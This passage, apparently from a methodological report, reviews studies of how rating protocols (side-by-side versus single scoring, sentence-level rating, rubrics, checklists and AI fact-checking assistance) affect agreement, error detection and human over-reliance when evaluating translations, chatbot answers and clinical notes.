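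In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested layouts with up to four translations. They started from Error Span Annotation (ESA), a simpler relative of MQM in which raters highlight major and minor errors without categorizing them, then score the translation from 0 to 100. Nine AI systems and one human translator translated 97 English segments into Japanese, and professional translators rated the results. A rater saw all of a document's translations in the same layout, spread over several screens. Two sets of raters each did all the work, so the researchers could calculate the average difference between two people's scores for the same translation.

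| Translations on screen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between two raters (points) | 20.0 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Difference between one rater's repeat scores (points) | 9.7 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| Seconds per segment | 77.8 | 55.4 | 53.7 | 59.3 |
| Marked errors per segment | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Average score of the ten translators | 72.9 | 79.7 | 76.9 | 76.8 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at once, the layout with the least disagreement between raters and the shortest time. The 31% time saving is substantial, but the improvement in agreement is less certain, because it mostly disappears with a fourth translation, and raters who unknowingly scored the same translation twice were no more consistent with three on screen than with one.

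Part of the improvement may also come from scores bunching together. All ten translators had higher average scores when several translations shared the screen, and with three on screen, the gap between the best and worst average shrank from 22.4 to 18.7 points. When scores move closer together, differences between raters tend to shrink too, even if the raters are no better at telling good translations from bad ones. The correlation between a ranking based on part of the data and the full ranking does not depend on the spread of scores, and it rose only from 0.802 to 0.813.

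A smaller trial kept the layout the same and changed the guidance. Raters saw one translation at a time under either the old ESA protocol or a revised one with clearer guidelines, a detailed tutorial and a colour-coded scale that described each score range. Under the revised protocol, disagreement between raters fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, marked errors rose from 2.8 to 3.5 per segment, and time per segment rose from 151 to 167 seconds. Zouhar and colleagues write that stability also rose, but it was practically unchanged in their figures, at 0.964 before and 0.962 after.

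Disagreement fell in both experiments, but raters marked more errors with the better guidance and fewer with the extra translations. An organiser who looked only at agreement would see similar improvements in both.

### Fewer false alarms or more misses?

The drop from 1.9 to 1.5 marks per segment could mean that raters wrongly marked fewer correct passages, or that they missed more real errors. Suppose 100 segments contain 170 real errors, and raters who see three translations at once make 150 marks, of which 120 are real errors and 30 are false alarms. Raters who see one translation at a time make 190 marks. If those are 120 real errors and 70 false alarms, showing three translations makes the ratings more accurate without missing any more errors. If they are 160 real errors and 30 false alarms, showing three translations lowers the detection rate from 94% to 71%.

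The first reading is plausible because raters can learn from the alternatives. A rater who suspects that a phrase is wrong may see that two other translations also use it. Seeing how translations usually differ may also stop raters from marking wording as an error just because they would have chosen something else.

Raters who have to follow three texts at once may also read each one less closely. The shorter time per translation doesn't prove this, since they read the source only once for all three. If reading the source takes 36 seconds and checking each translation takes 42, one translation takes 78 seconds, while three average 54 seconds each with no less checking. Both figures almost exactly match the observed times. The same calculation predicts 51 seconds each for four translations, but raters took 59, so it is only a rough model.

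A comparison between the two campaigns makes it harder to rule out missed errors. With the same revised protocol and one translation on screen, raters in the small trial marked 3.5 errors per segment, while raters in the main campaign marked 1.9 in less than half the time. The small trial covered only four of the ten translators, but their translations were probably not much worse than the rest, since those four averaged 71.6 in the main campaign, close to the overall average of 72.9. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of raters and systems. Either the first group marked many things that were not errors, or the second group missed many errors even with only one translation on screen.

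The researchers expected that finding a mistake in one translation would help raters find it in another. If so, a translation should get lower scores when it appears next to similar ones, which are more likely to share its mistakes. They found an average effect of only −0.2 points. This is weak evidence against one supposed benefit of the layout, although the test measured scores rather than error marks.

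An independent expert who doesn't know which layout was used could check a sample of the errors that raters marked under only one of the two layouts. This would help show whether the missing marks were mostly mistakes.

### When ratings and rankings contradict each other

The translation studies kept detailed error marks, but chatbot developers often collect only a score or a choice. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether scores and choices rank responses the same way. One group of 13 crowd workers scored single responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the same responses in pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers then converted the scores into rankings and compared them with the choices for 500 pairs.

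The two protocols gave different results for 59.4% of pairs. In most of these cases, one protocol produced a tie and the other a winner. They produced opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs and the same winner in 27.3%. Many matches would occur by chance, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is only 0.11.

Different people did the two tasks, so it is unclear how much of this inconsistency comes from the layout. Much of it could be ordinary disagreement between raters. When a fourth person in the paper ranked the same pairs as three others, that person's choices matched the group's 62.7% of the time, with half credit where only one side called a tie. Scoring the ratings against the rankings in the same way gives 63.1%, although the comparison is imperfect because group verdicts should be more stable than one person's. The inconsistency was also greater for close pairs. The two responses'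 scores differed by 1.28 points on average where the protocols gave opposite winners, compared with 1.58 where they gave the same winner.

Raters' explanations suggest that the layout does have some effect. In one task, the chatbot had to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people peeling something. Neither response contained a blank, and the second was also far too long and broke more of the rules. People who scored the responses separately checked them against the instructions and gave the first a 4 and the second a 2. Two of the three people who compared them preferred the second, and one of those two called the first "kind of boring in comparison". In another example, people who compared two decent answers discussed small differences between them, while people who scored them separately explained why each was good. For a simple factual question with one right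 and one wrong answer, both groups gave the same reasons and reached the same verdict.

These are selected examples from a set of 50 instructions. Bansal and colleagues also describe opposite cases, where people choosing between two responses cared more about accuracy than those scoring them separately. The examples do not show that either layout generally makes raters stricter about facts.

The choice of protocol can nevertheless change which system appears better. The researchers trained one reward model on scores and another on rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca. When people judged the results by ranking, the ranking-trained model improved Alpaca's win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points, and the score-trained model improved it by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the gains were 4.3 points with the ranking-trained model and 5.0 with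 the score-trained model. These systems are obsolete, but any developer who trains and evaluates with the same protocol faces the same problem, because part of the measured improvement may be specific to that protocol.

With enough judgments per item, side-by-side and single-response rating can give similar results. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) turned people's pairwise choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each item's strength from its wins and losses. In one dataset, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with scores that experts gave directly. AI raters do not always benefit from comparison either. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), they matched the reference labels about equally well under both protocols, with no statistically significant difference. Many of the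 models gave every item the same score when rating singly, but one that varied its scores reached a kappa of 0.353, compared with 0.245 for its pairwise judgments.

### Experts comparing paintings

The most controlled comparison of agreement under the two methods is *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 specialists judged 150 Chinese paintings on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Each specialist scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and, after a two-day break, compared 612 pairs of the same paintings.

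The experts' rankings were more alike when they came from comparisons than when they came from scores. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. This overstates the advantage, because each comparison-based ranking used 612 comparisons, while each score-based ranking used only 50 scores. For a fairer test, the researchers converted the scores into verdicts on the same 612 pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for converted scores. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared them directly and on 28.7% when the verdicts came from scores.

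Experts used the scale differently, with average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65, even though each had first studied reference paintings for the assigned category. But as in the translation study, converting each expert's scores into choices removes any constant leniency, so the remaining gap must have another cause. One is that equal scores become a tie, even if the expert would prefer one of the paintings. Another is that scoring always came first, so the experts knew the paintings better when they compared them.

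The extra agreement also took much more time to get, with about 108 hours in total for the comparisons and about 7 for the scores. For most budgets, hiring more people to give scores would be a serious alternative. Because beauty is a matter of taste, higher agreement here doesn't mean the experts detected more flaws.

### What a preference leaves out

Suppose a chatbot gives two answers to a medical question, and both contain the same wrong dosage. A rater who notices the error still has to choose one, so the choice will depend on something else, such as clarity. In the fill-in-the-blank example, one rater explained that neither question contained a blank, but the recorded preference couldn't show a flaw that both questions shared, however expert or careful the rater was.

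Reward models trained on preferences inherit the problem. Bansal and colleagues used the common training objective, which penalises the model by

$$-\log \sigma\big(g(a) - g(b)\big)$$

where $g(a)$ and $g(b)$ are the reward model's scores for the preferred and the rejected response, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts the difference into a probability. If the wrong dosage ought to lower both scores by the same amount, the difference stays the same, and so does the penalty. The reward model can learn that the dosage is bad only from pairs in which one response gets it right.

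Two answers from the same model to the same question often contain the same mistake. Suppose 10% of answers contain a certain false claim. If errors were independent, only 10% of those answers would be paired with another that contains the claim. If the second answer instead repeats it 70% of the time, raters' preferences cannot reflect the claim for 70% of the answers that contain it. Pairing answers from different models would probably help, unless those models make the same mistakes.

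Allowing ties does not help much. Raters in Bansal and colleagues' study could choose "Equally Good/Bad", so a pair of excellent answers and a pair of dangerous ones could receive the same label. The researchers dropped all ties before training the reward model on rankings because its objective requires a preferred answer.

This limitation comes from recording only a preference, which a side-by-side layout doesn't require. Raters in both translation studies saw several texts at once and marked the errors in each, so they recorded any shared errors they noticed. A company could do the same for chatbots by asking raters to flag false claims in both answers before choosing between them, or to judge each sentence separately. A cheaper option is to replace the single tie button with "both acceptable" and "both unacceptable".

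Preferences are also only relative. They can show that a new version of a chatbot beats the old one, but not whether either is safe to release. Zhao and colleagues needed some of their experts' scores to put the paintings on a scale from 1 to 5, and chose scores for paintings on which the experts had largely agreed. When they left these scores out, their two statistical methods for turning preferences into scores differed by 0.28 points on average, up from 0.16. For error detection, raters could similarly check a random sample of answers one by one and count the flaws, which would at least show how often the winning answer was still bad.

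## Comparisons without an answer key: rubrics, checklists and sentence-level rating

Besides the layout, organisers can change the rubric or ask raters to judge single sentences instead of whole answers. Such changes often raise agreement, but without an answer key it is hard to tell whether raters are finding more flaws or using a narrower definition of a flaw.

### Two ways a rubric can raise agreement

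Suppose 20 of the company's 100 medical answers quote a dosage that doctors have since revised. Under the instruction "Mark any false claim", two raters each flag a random half of the 20, so they agree on only about 10. If the company adds the rule "Look up the current dosage and flag any difference", and each rater independently catches 95% of the outdated dosages, they agree on about 18. If the company instead adds the rule "Ignore dosages that were once correct", neither rater flags any of the outdated dosages, so they agree on all 20.

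Both rules raise agreement, but the one that leaves every outdated dosage unflagged raises it more. The narrower definition could still be appropriate, since the company might care only about invented claims. Flags per rater rise from about 10 to 19 under the first rule and fall to zero under the second, which hints at why agreement rose in each case. In the translation trial with clearer guidelines, disagreement fell while error marks rose. This is consistent with better detection, though nobody checked whether the extra marks were right.

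### Whole answers and single sentences

Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, hired six physicians to rate 300 answers to 100 questions from users of a health app. Each question had one answer from a doctor and two from older AI models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Under one protocol, the physicians judged the answer as a whole. Under the other, they judged one highlighted sentence at a time in the context of the answer, up to six sentences per answer. Three physicians rated each answer, alternating between the protocols in batches.

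The physicians rated how much they agreed that the text was correct, relevant to the question and communicated risks. The researchers reduced these ratings to "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", then calculated Randolph's kappa. They also combined the sentence ratings into a rating for the whole answer. An answer counted as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, as relevant if any sentence was relevant, and as communicating risks if any sentence did so.

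| | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentences combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues recommend sentence-level rating for correctness and whole-answer rating for relevance. Rating an answer sentence by sentence took 460 seconds, compared with 239 for rating it as a whole, so an organiser could get nearly two whole-answer ratings for the price of one sentence-level rating.

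To save time, they suggest rating only three sentences per answer, because the results correlated strongly (above 0.8) with those from six. That is reasonable for estimating a system's average quality but not for catching individual errors. If one of six sentences is false, a random sample of three will miss it half the time.

### How much of the gain comes from easy items?

Randolph's kappa can look high when almost every item gets the same label. Calculating raw agreement from the kappas shows that the physicians gave the same rating 83% of the time for whole answers and 93% for sentences. But the average correctness rating also rose, from 0.88 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two raters who each passed 97% of sentences at random would agree on about 94% of all sentences.

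A kappa based on how often raters used each label corrects for this. The published averages combine neutral and negative ratings, but they allow a rough calculation for the two extremes. If none of these ratings were neutral, kappa would be about 0.20 for whole answers and −0.03 for sentences. If all of them were neutral, it would be about 0.53 and 0.46. Judging single sentences does not raise kappa in either case. It would still improve agreement only if neutral ratings made up a much larger share of the combined ratings for sentences than for whole answers.

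So the rise from 0.74 to 0.90 may mean only that the physicians found less to object to. It doesn't show that they judged the sentences badly. Because they rated so few sentences incorrect, the study provides little information about whether physicians notice the same errors.

The change is clearest in the doctors' own answers, whose average correctness rating was 0.78 when the physicians judged whole answers and 0.99 when they judged sentences. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters judging whole answers marked the doctors' answers down for being shorter than the AI models' answers. If so, sentence-level rating removed false alarms. It may also have hidden real problems, since two sentences can each seem correct alone but contradict each other, and the researchers acknowledge that the method can miss errors between sentences. An independent check of the answers that were marked down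 only when judged whole would show which explanation is right.

Each physician rated six answers again at the end of the study. Their correctness ratings matched their earlier ones 97% of the time for whole answers and 86% of the time for sentences. Six answers are too few to establish a difference, but the result is also a reason for caution, because physicians were no more consistent with themselves when they rated single sentences.

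### Why relevance and omissions suffer

A sentence's relevance depends on what it contributes to the whole answer. One patient asked whether the acne drug Accutane is like an antibiotic and whether it would affect a baby. One sentence in the doctor's answer said that the drug treats severe acne. That sentence answers neither question, so one rater could call it irrelevant and another could call it useful background. Raters judging the whole answer don't have to decide this, because the answer clearly addresses the questions. One physician in the study found the highlighted sentences "kind of tricky" because they had to be read in context.

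Omissions are harder still, because no sentence contains them. If the Accutane answer had left out the warning about birth defects, every remaining sentence could still be correct and relevant, and a rater who noticed the gap would have no obvious sentence to mark. The question about risks doesn't solve this. A sentence explaining what a drug does needn't mention its dangers, but raters must still decide whether to penalise it for leaving them out. Agreement on risks was low even for whole answers, probably because the physicians had to imagine what the answer should have said. Bologna and colleagues suggest that a checklist of risks might help.

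In How2Everything, a project on AI-written instructions, raters compared the AI's steps with reference steps from a web page. In one example, the AI explained how to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment but left out the 30 days that the co-owners have to respond. A rater who knows no property law can spot the omission by comparing the two lists.

### Checklists and missing facts

The most detailed evidence on checklists for omissions comes from AI raters. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, took medical consultation notes that they had checked against the transcripts and made copies that each had one fact removed, added or altered. They showed the AI raters the transcript and one version of the note at a time. Because the researchers had planted the flaws, they could measure whether the raters detected them.

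They tried eight simple designs, which differed in what the AI rater checked, how it answered and how often it ran. When the flawed note contained added or altered facts, the AI raters scored it below the intact one in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the flawed note left facts out, the figure was 50% to 63%, and random scoring would give 50%.

Asking about missing information mostly lowered the threshold for flagging. One design used a single yes-or-no verdict on whether the transcript supported the note, and it flagged 9.6% of notes with omissions and 8.9% of intact notes. When the researchers also asked whether anything important was missing, these rates rose to 40.3% and 31.8%. Sensitivity ($d'$) rose only from about 0.04 to 0.23, so the fourfold rise in the detection rate overstates the improvement.

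An ordinary checklist hardly helped. One AI rater wrote about 25 questions for each consultation and answered them all, but gave the note with the omission a lower score in only 65% of pairs. An AI system did better with a more thorough method, first listing the facts in the transcript and then checking whether each one appeared in the note. This replaced an open question about missing information with specific ones, such as whether the note mentions a penicillin allergy.

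One version of this method caught 24.6% of the omissions with a false alarm rate of 2.7%, and another caught 36.9% with a false alarm rate of 6.2%. Both versions have a $d'$ of about 1.2, and both missed most of the omissions. The researchers chose the flagging rules after seeing the results, so performance on new notes may be worse.

People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the factual errors. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose. A checklist could still help people, but only with the facts it lists.

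### Itemised checks and overall scores

An organiser can also ask about each kind of error separately instead of for one overall score. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared the two methods on 900 texts, mostly from AI models of that time. One group of crowd workers answered yes or no to a list of questions, such as whether a text contained a factual error or repeated itself. Another group gave each text a score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

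The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source text lowered it much less, so a system could make them and still score well. However, the regression relied on the workers' own error marks, and the workers agreed least on factual errors (Gwet's AC1 of 0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals). Unreliable marks tend to make such estimates too small, so factual errors may matter more to people than the regression suggests.

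Workers asked separate questions about a text did not always judge each quality independently. Hosking and colleagues showed workers some texts that an AI model had written for a different prompt. These texts were irrelevant but no more likely to be false, and workers were told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. They still marked more factual errors in these texts. Two raters who both dislike an answer could therefore agree that it is false without checking its claims.

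The list can also change the overall score. Workers who checked for specific errors before giving a score put more weight on those errors than workers who gave only a score. An organiser may want this, but scores collected with the list are then not comparable to scores collected without it.

The researchers also tested whether confident wording hides errors. They told AI models to write either cautiously or assertively, without telling the workers, and labelled some of the texts themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table gives the share of texts with factual errors, excluding refusals.

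| Wording | Errors found by crowd workers | Errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive texts, while the workers found the fewest there. If the researchers' labels are right, the workers caught at most about 9% of the false assertive texts, even if all their flags were correct. For cautious texts, the limit is about 57%.

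These figures are imprecise. Judging by the percentages, the researchers found only 6 to 14 false texts for each kind of wording, and they knew what they were testing. They also took the most common answer among four workers, so an error that only one worker noticed was not counted. Some of the gap may therefore come from this voting rule rather than individual workers. Even so, it is hard to explain why workers reported fewer errors in assertive texts unless the wording influenced them.

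### Training raters on what counts

In *How2Everything* (2026), Chang, Lo and colleagues asked people to judge whether AI-written instructions contained a critical failure, meaning a problem that would stop the user from achieving the goal. Agreement was low in the pilot rounds (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.273). Many raters flagged every difference from the reference steps. Others overlooked obvious failures because the text read smoothly, much as crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study had trusted assertive texts.

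The researchers improved the training materials and added examples showing where harmless differences end and critical failures begin. If the goal was to make a terracotta pot as a gift, for instance, a different gift message did not count as a failure. They then gave candidates a short test and kept the three who best understood the task. In the final round, these three judged 200 examples with an alpha of 0.593.

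Chang and colleagues changed the materials and the raters at the same time, so their separate effects are unknown. The test also favoured people who already agreed with the researchers about what counted as a failure. The new examples probably narrowed the definition by excluding harmless differences, and also directed attention to real failures. Chang and colleagues could not measure how many failures the final raters still missed because, unlike researchers who have tested rule-based instructions, they had no known answers to compare against.

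Agreement also depended on what the researchers measured. The alpha of 0.593 is for whether an example contained any critical failure. For where the first failure occurred, alpha was only 0.307. Under the first measure, two raters count as agreeing even if one objects to a skipped waiting period and the other to a harmless change in wording. A pass-or-fail verdict may be enough for ranking systems, but a developer who wants to fix the failures needs to know where they are.

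### The written criterion and the error rate

The definition of an error can change the measured error rate more than the choice of rater does. A companion study, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), examined 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, which write clinical notes from recorded consultations. AI models proposed thousands of possible errors, and other AI runs accepted or rejected each one. For a sample of 115 notes with 1,295 possible errors, the researchers compared two instructions. The strict instruction was to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to do so. The lenient one was to accept a possible error, even a minor one, if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected.

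| AI reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors accepted | Notes with at least one accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle splits | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

One company could therefore report that about a quarter of the notes contain an error, and another that nearly all of the same notes do. The lenient instruction led Claude Opus 5 to accept 902 more possible errors and to reject none that it had accepted before, which is what a lower threshold for flagging would produce. Changing the model under the strict instruction made much less difference, though it still doubled the share of notes with an error.

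Two clinicians checked small samples without knowing the panel's verdicts. They upheld 32 of the 33 accepted errors, so the strict panel raised few false alarms. But they also judged all 13 of the rejected errors to be genuine. Those 13 came from the 1,697 possible errors in the full study that the panel considered important but rejected. If half of the 1,697 were genuine, the panel rejected more real errors than the 618 it accepted. Thirteen cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and one of the clinicians was an author, but the strict criterion appears to have limited false alarms while also causing the panel to miss many real errors.

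The criterion also affected which errors counted. The strict panel accepted 4.3% of the sampled complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer accepted 88.5%. It is easy to argue that such text is harmless, but most people would want it moved. In the full study, the panel accepted 32.2% of possible errors in doses and other measurements but only 6.1% of possible omissions. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but has to judge whether a missing fact was important enough to include.

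Fox and colleagues use these results to interpret earlier audits by human reviewers, in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors, compared with only 23% in their own study. They argue that differences in method alone could produce disagreements of this size. Their experiment supports this for the total number of errors, but less so for the share that are omissions. With Claude Opus 5, switching to the lenient instruction raised that share only from 22% to 28%, and with GPT-5.5 it reached 34% under the strict one. The rest of the gap must come from something else, such as how researchers searched for possible errors or which scribes they tested.

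A narrower definition of error can also lower the error rate by excluding false positives. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) tested two ways of deciding whether a consultation supported the claims in an AI-written note. An AI rater marked an average of 35.2% of claims as unsupported when it required literal support, and 9.1% when it also accepted reasonable clinical inferences, which was close to the 10.4% that human annotators found. Under the literal standard, the rater had flagged harmless translations into medical terms, such as "dyspnea on exertion" for a patient who gets breathless on the stairs.

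But the broader standard also accepted a diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease that the physician had never stated, because it fitted the symptoms and medication. Some readers would consider that a serious error, since the note attributes the diagnosis to the physician. The AI rater and the human annotators may also have flagged different claims, even though their average rates were similar.

### Consensus among AI raters

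Rubrics can also increase agreement between AI raters. In their study of omissions, Fox and colleagues had AI models grade how important each fact was. Two models had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.18 without a written rubric, while another pair reached 0.66 with one. The researchers also changed one model and the set of facts, so the rubric may not account for the whole increase. The rubric changed the grading standard too, leading the models to give more severe grades.

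Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested more directly whether such agreement brings AI raters closer to people. They had five AI raters score news summaries that experts had already rated, and identified the parts of the rubric that caused the most disagreement. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote those parts without seeing any human ratings. Krippendorff's alpha among the AI raters rose by 0.069 from 0.577 (95% confidence interval for the change: 0.046 to 0.092). Their rank correlation with the experts changed by −0.007 (interval: −0.037 to 0.021), so the study could have missed a small improvement but not a large one.

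Rewriting the same number of randomly chosen undisputed parts barely affected agreement among the AI raters, so the gain probably didn't come simply from a longer or more detailed rubric. On two other datasets, of medical conversations and chatbot dialogue, neither kind of agreement met the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance for an effect.

Other rubric changes do seem to bring AI raters closer to people. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found that in essay scoring and instruction following, adding context and representative examples tended to raise agreement with human ratings, while more complex rubrics tended to lower it. The effect depended on the model. For word choice in one set of essays, an edited rubric raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores from 0.452 to 0.554 but lowered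 Llama 3.1's from 0.547 to 0.507.

The two studies may differ because their examples came from different sources. Huynh and colleagues chose essays that people had scored as good, average and poor, so the AI raters could see how people applied the criteria. Han and Kim's examples were items on which all five AI raters already agreed. A rater could learn from these how to match the other AI raters, but not where all five differed from people. Neither study tested whether human raters respond in the same way, though Lee and colleagues' pairs of researchers also reached agreement that did not carry over to other people.

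## Experiments with an answer key: fact-checking tools

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used an answer key to test an AI assistant that helps raters check facts. Raters did best when they saw the evidence the assistant had found but not its verdict. The advantage was modest and disappeared in a later round with more practised raters.

### The task and the assistant

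The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters saw the whole answer but judged only one sentence. A typical example, from an answer about green lakes, is the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilise algae. A sentence counted as accurate only if every factual claim in it was accurate.

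Three people trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence, and the majority label served as the answer key. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of these labels and found them very accurate, but gave no error rate. Any mistakes in the key are probably concentrated in the hardest sentences, which matter most in the experiments below.

The raters being tested came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. They took a short tutorial and a quiz, then worked for the rest of the one-hour session and could search the web.

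The assistant is a version of the AI model Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on fact-checks that people had written. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It selects word-for-word quotes from the search results.
4. It explains whether the quotes support each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence.

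The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that reached this verdict, and it could range from 0.5 to 1.

When the AI assistant rated sentences alone, it matched the answer key on 87.7% of them, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters. People did better only where the assistant's confidence was low. On the 280 sentences with a confidence score of 0.62 or less, the human raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the assistant 60.5%. Jain and colleagues focused on these 280 because, according to a review they cite, AI assistance is more likely to help where people alone outperform the AI alone.

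### Ten versions of the screen

The researchers then ran ten experiments, each with a separate group of raters. One group worked without the assistant. A second saw only its search results, and a third saw the search results and the selected quotes. Six more groups saw various combinations of the quotes with reasoning, the verdict and the confidence score. The last group saw a "debate" between two outputs, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and the other with arguments that it was inaccurate. All the assisted groups read warnings that the information could be misleading.

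Only the search results with quotes improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, to 73.3% from 67.3% for unaided raters (p = 0.023). Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with the debate. One caption in the paper lists the unaided figure as 69.3%, but 67.3% fits the detailed results.

Because the researchers compared nine versions with the unaided group, one of them could have done better by chance. If none had any effect, nine independent tests would still produce a p-value this low about 19% of the time. Raters who saw the quotes did significantly better than only two of the other assisted groups, those who saw the debate and those who saw the verdict with a confidence score. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that quotes help, but weak evidence that they help more than most other kinds of assistance.

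None of the versions saved time. Raters took longer per sentence with every kind of assistance, and longest when they saw only search results.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The average accuracies conceal large differences between sentences where the assistant's verdict was right and those where it was wrong.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the assistant was right | Accuracy where it was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 |
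|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is estimated from the other figures. It implies that raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict did slightly worse than a coin toss when the assistant was wrong. Seeing the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points on the 60% of sentences where the assistant was right, but lowered it by about 16 points on the rest, which cancelled most of the gain.

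Jain and colleagues measure under-reliance as the share of sentences that raters get wrong when the assistant is right. This share was about 21% with the quotes and 14% with the reasoning and verdict. They measure over-reliance as the fall in accuracy, compared with unaided raters, when the assistant is wrong. Accuracy did not fall with the quotes, but it fell by about 16 percentage points with the reasoning and verdict.

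Raters working without the assistant got 28.7% of the same sentences wrong, so much of what the measure counts as under-reliance may be ordinary error.

Over-reliance was statistically significant in three versions, all of which showed the verdict with reasoning, a confidence score or both. It was not significant when raters saw only the verdict, but this doesn't show that a verdict alone is harmless. One version without a significant effect had an estimated effect almost as large as the verdict with a confidence score. The evidence of harm is strongest for showing reasoning and a verdict together.

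Neither warnings nor extra pay prevented over-reliance. When the researchers offered to double the hour's pay for raters who reached 80% accuracy, those who saw the reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unaided raters where the assistant was wrong. One explanation, from earlier research that Jain and colleagues cite, is that people defer to an AI system when checking its reasoning takes more effort than it seems worth. In other work they cite, people over-relied less when they had to make their own decision before seeing the AI system's. An organiser could do this by showing the assistant's verdict only after the rater has entered one.

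The finding that quotes did no harm when the assistant was wrong has two limitations. First, "wrong" refers to the assistant's verdict, which these raters didn't see. As the researchers acknowledge, the assistant may have found good evidence and misread it, so the result doesn't show that raters can cope with misleading quotes. Second, the estimate is imprecise. Judging by the standard errors for the other versions, the true effect could range from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 10.

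### Misses, false alarms and agreement

Jain and colleagues report only accuracy, which combines misses and false alarms, so a gain in accuracy may not mean that raters caught more false sentences. Suppose that 40 of 100 sentences are false, and that an unaided rater catches 24 of them and wrongly flags 17 of the 60 true ones. That rater judges 67 sentences correctly, and 73 with quotes. If the rater catches six more false sentences, the detection rate rises from 60% to 75%. If the rater instead wrongly flags six fewer true ones, the detection rate stays at 60%.

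Quotes could plausibly have raised accuracy by reducing false alarms. Raters could call a sentence "Unsupported" or "Disputed", and the researchers counted both as "Inaccurate". A rater who called a true sentence unsupported because they couldn't find a source raised a false alarm, which a relevant quote could have prevented. The researchers also counted "Can't confidently assess" as an error, whatever the correct answer was, so quotes could have raised accuracy by making raters more willing to give a verdict. A table of raters' answers for true and false sentences would show which of these happened.

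The researchers don't report agreement between raters either, but the accuracies allow a rough estimate. If raters err independently within each column of the table above, two unaided raters would agree on about 57% of the 280 sentences, two who saw the quotes on about 62%, and two who saw the reasoning and verdict on about 66%. A company that chose the version with the highest agreement would therefore show the verdict, even though raters were more accurate with the quotes.

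In this estimate, all the extra agreement from showing raters the assistant's verdict comes from sentences where the assistant was right. Where it was wrong, about half the raters followed it, and an even split produces the least possible agreement. A more persuasive assistant could raise agreement on those sentences too. If 80% of raters followed a wrong verdict, two raters would agree 68% of the time, nearly always on the wrong answer.

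### Evidence and explanations in an earlier study

An earlier experiment found a similar pattern with a much weaker AI model. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowd workers to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Half the claims were true. Some workers saw only the claim, and others also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia or a short explanation from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The explanation included a verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims.

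Workers were right 59% of the time with only the claim, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. But the similar accuracy averages again hide a large difference.

| What workers saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
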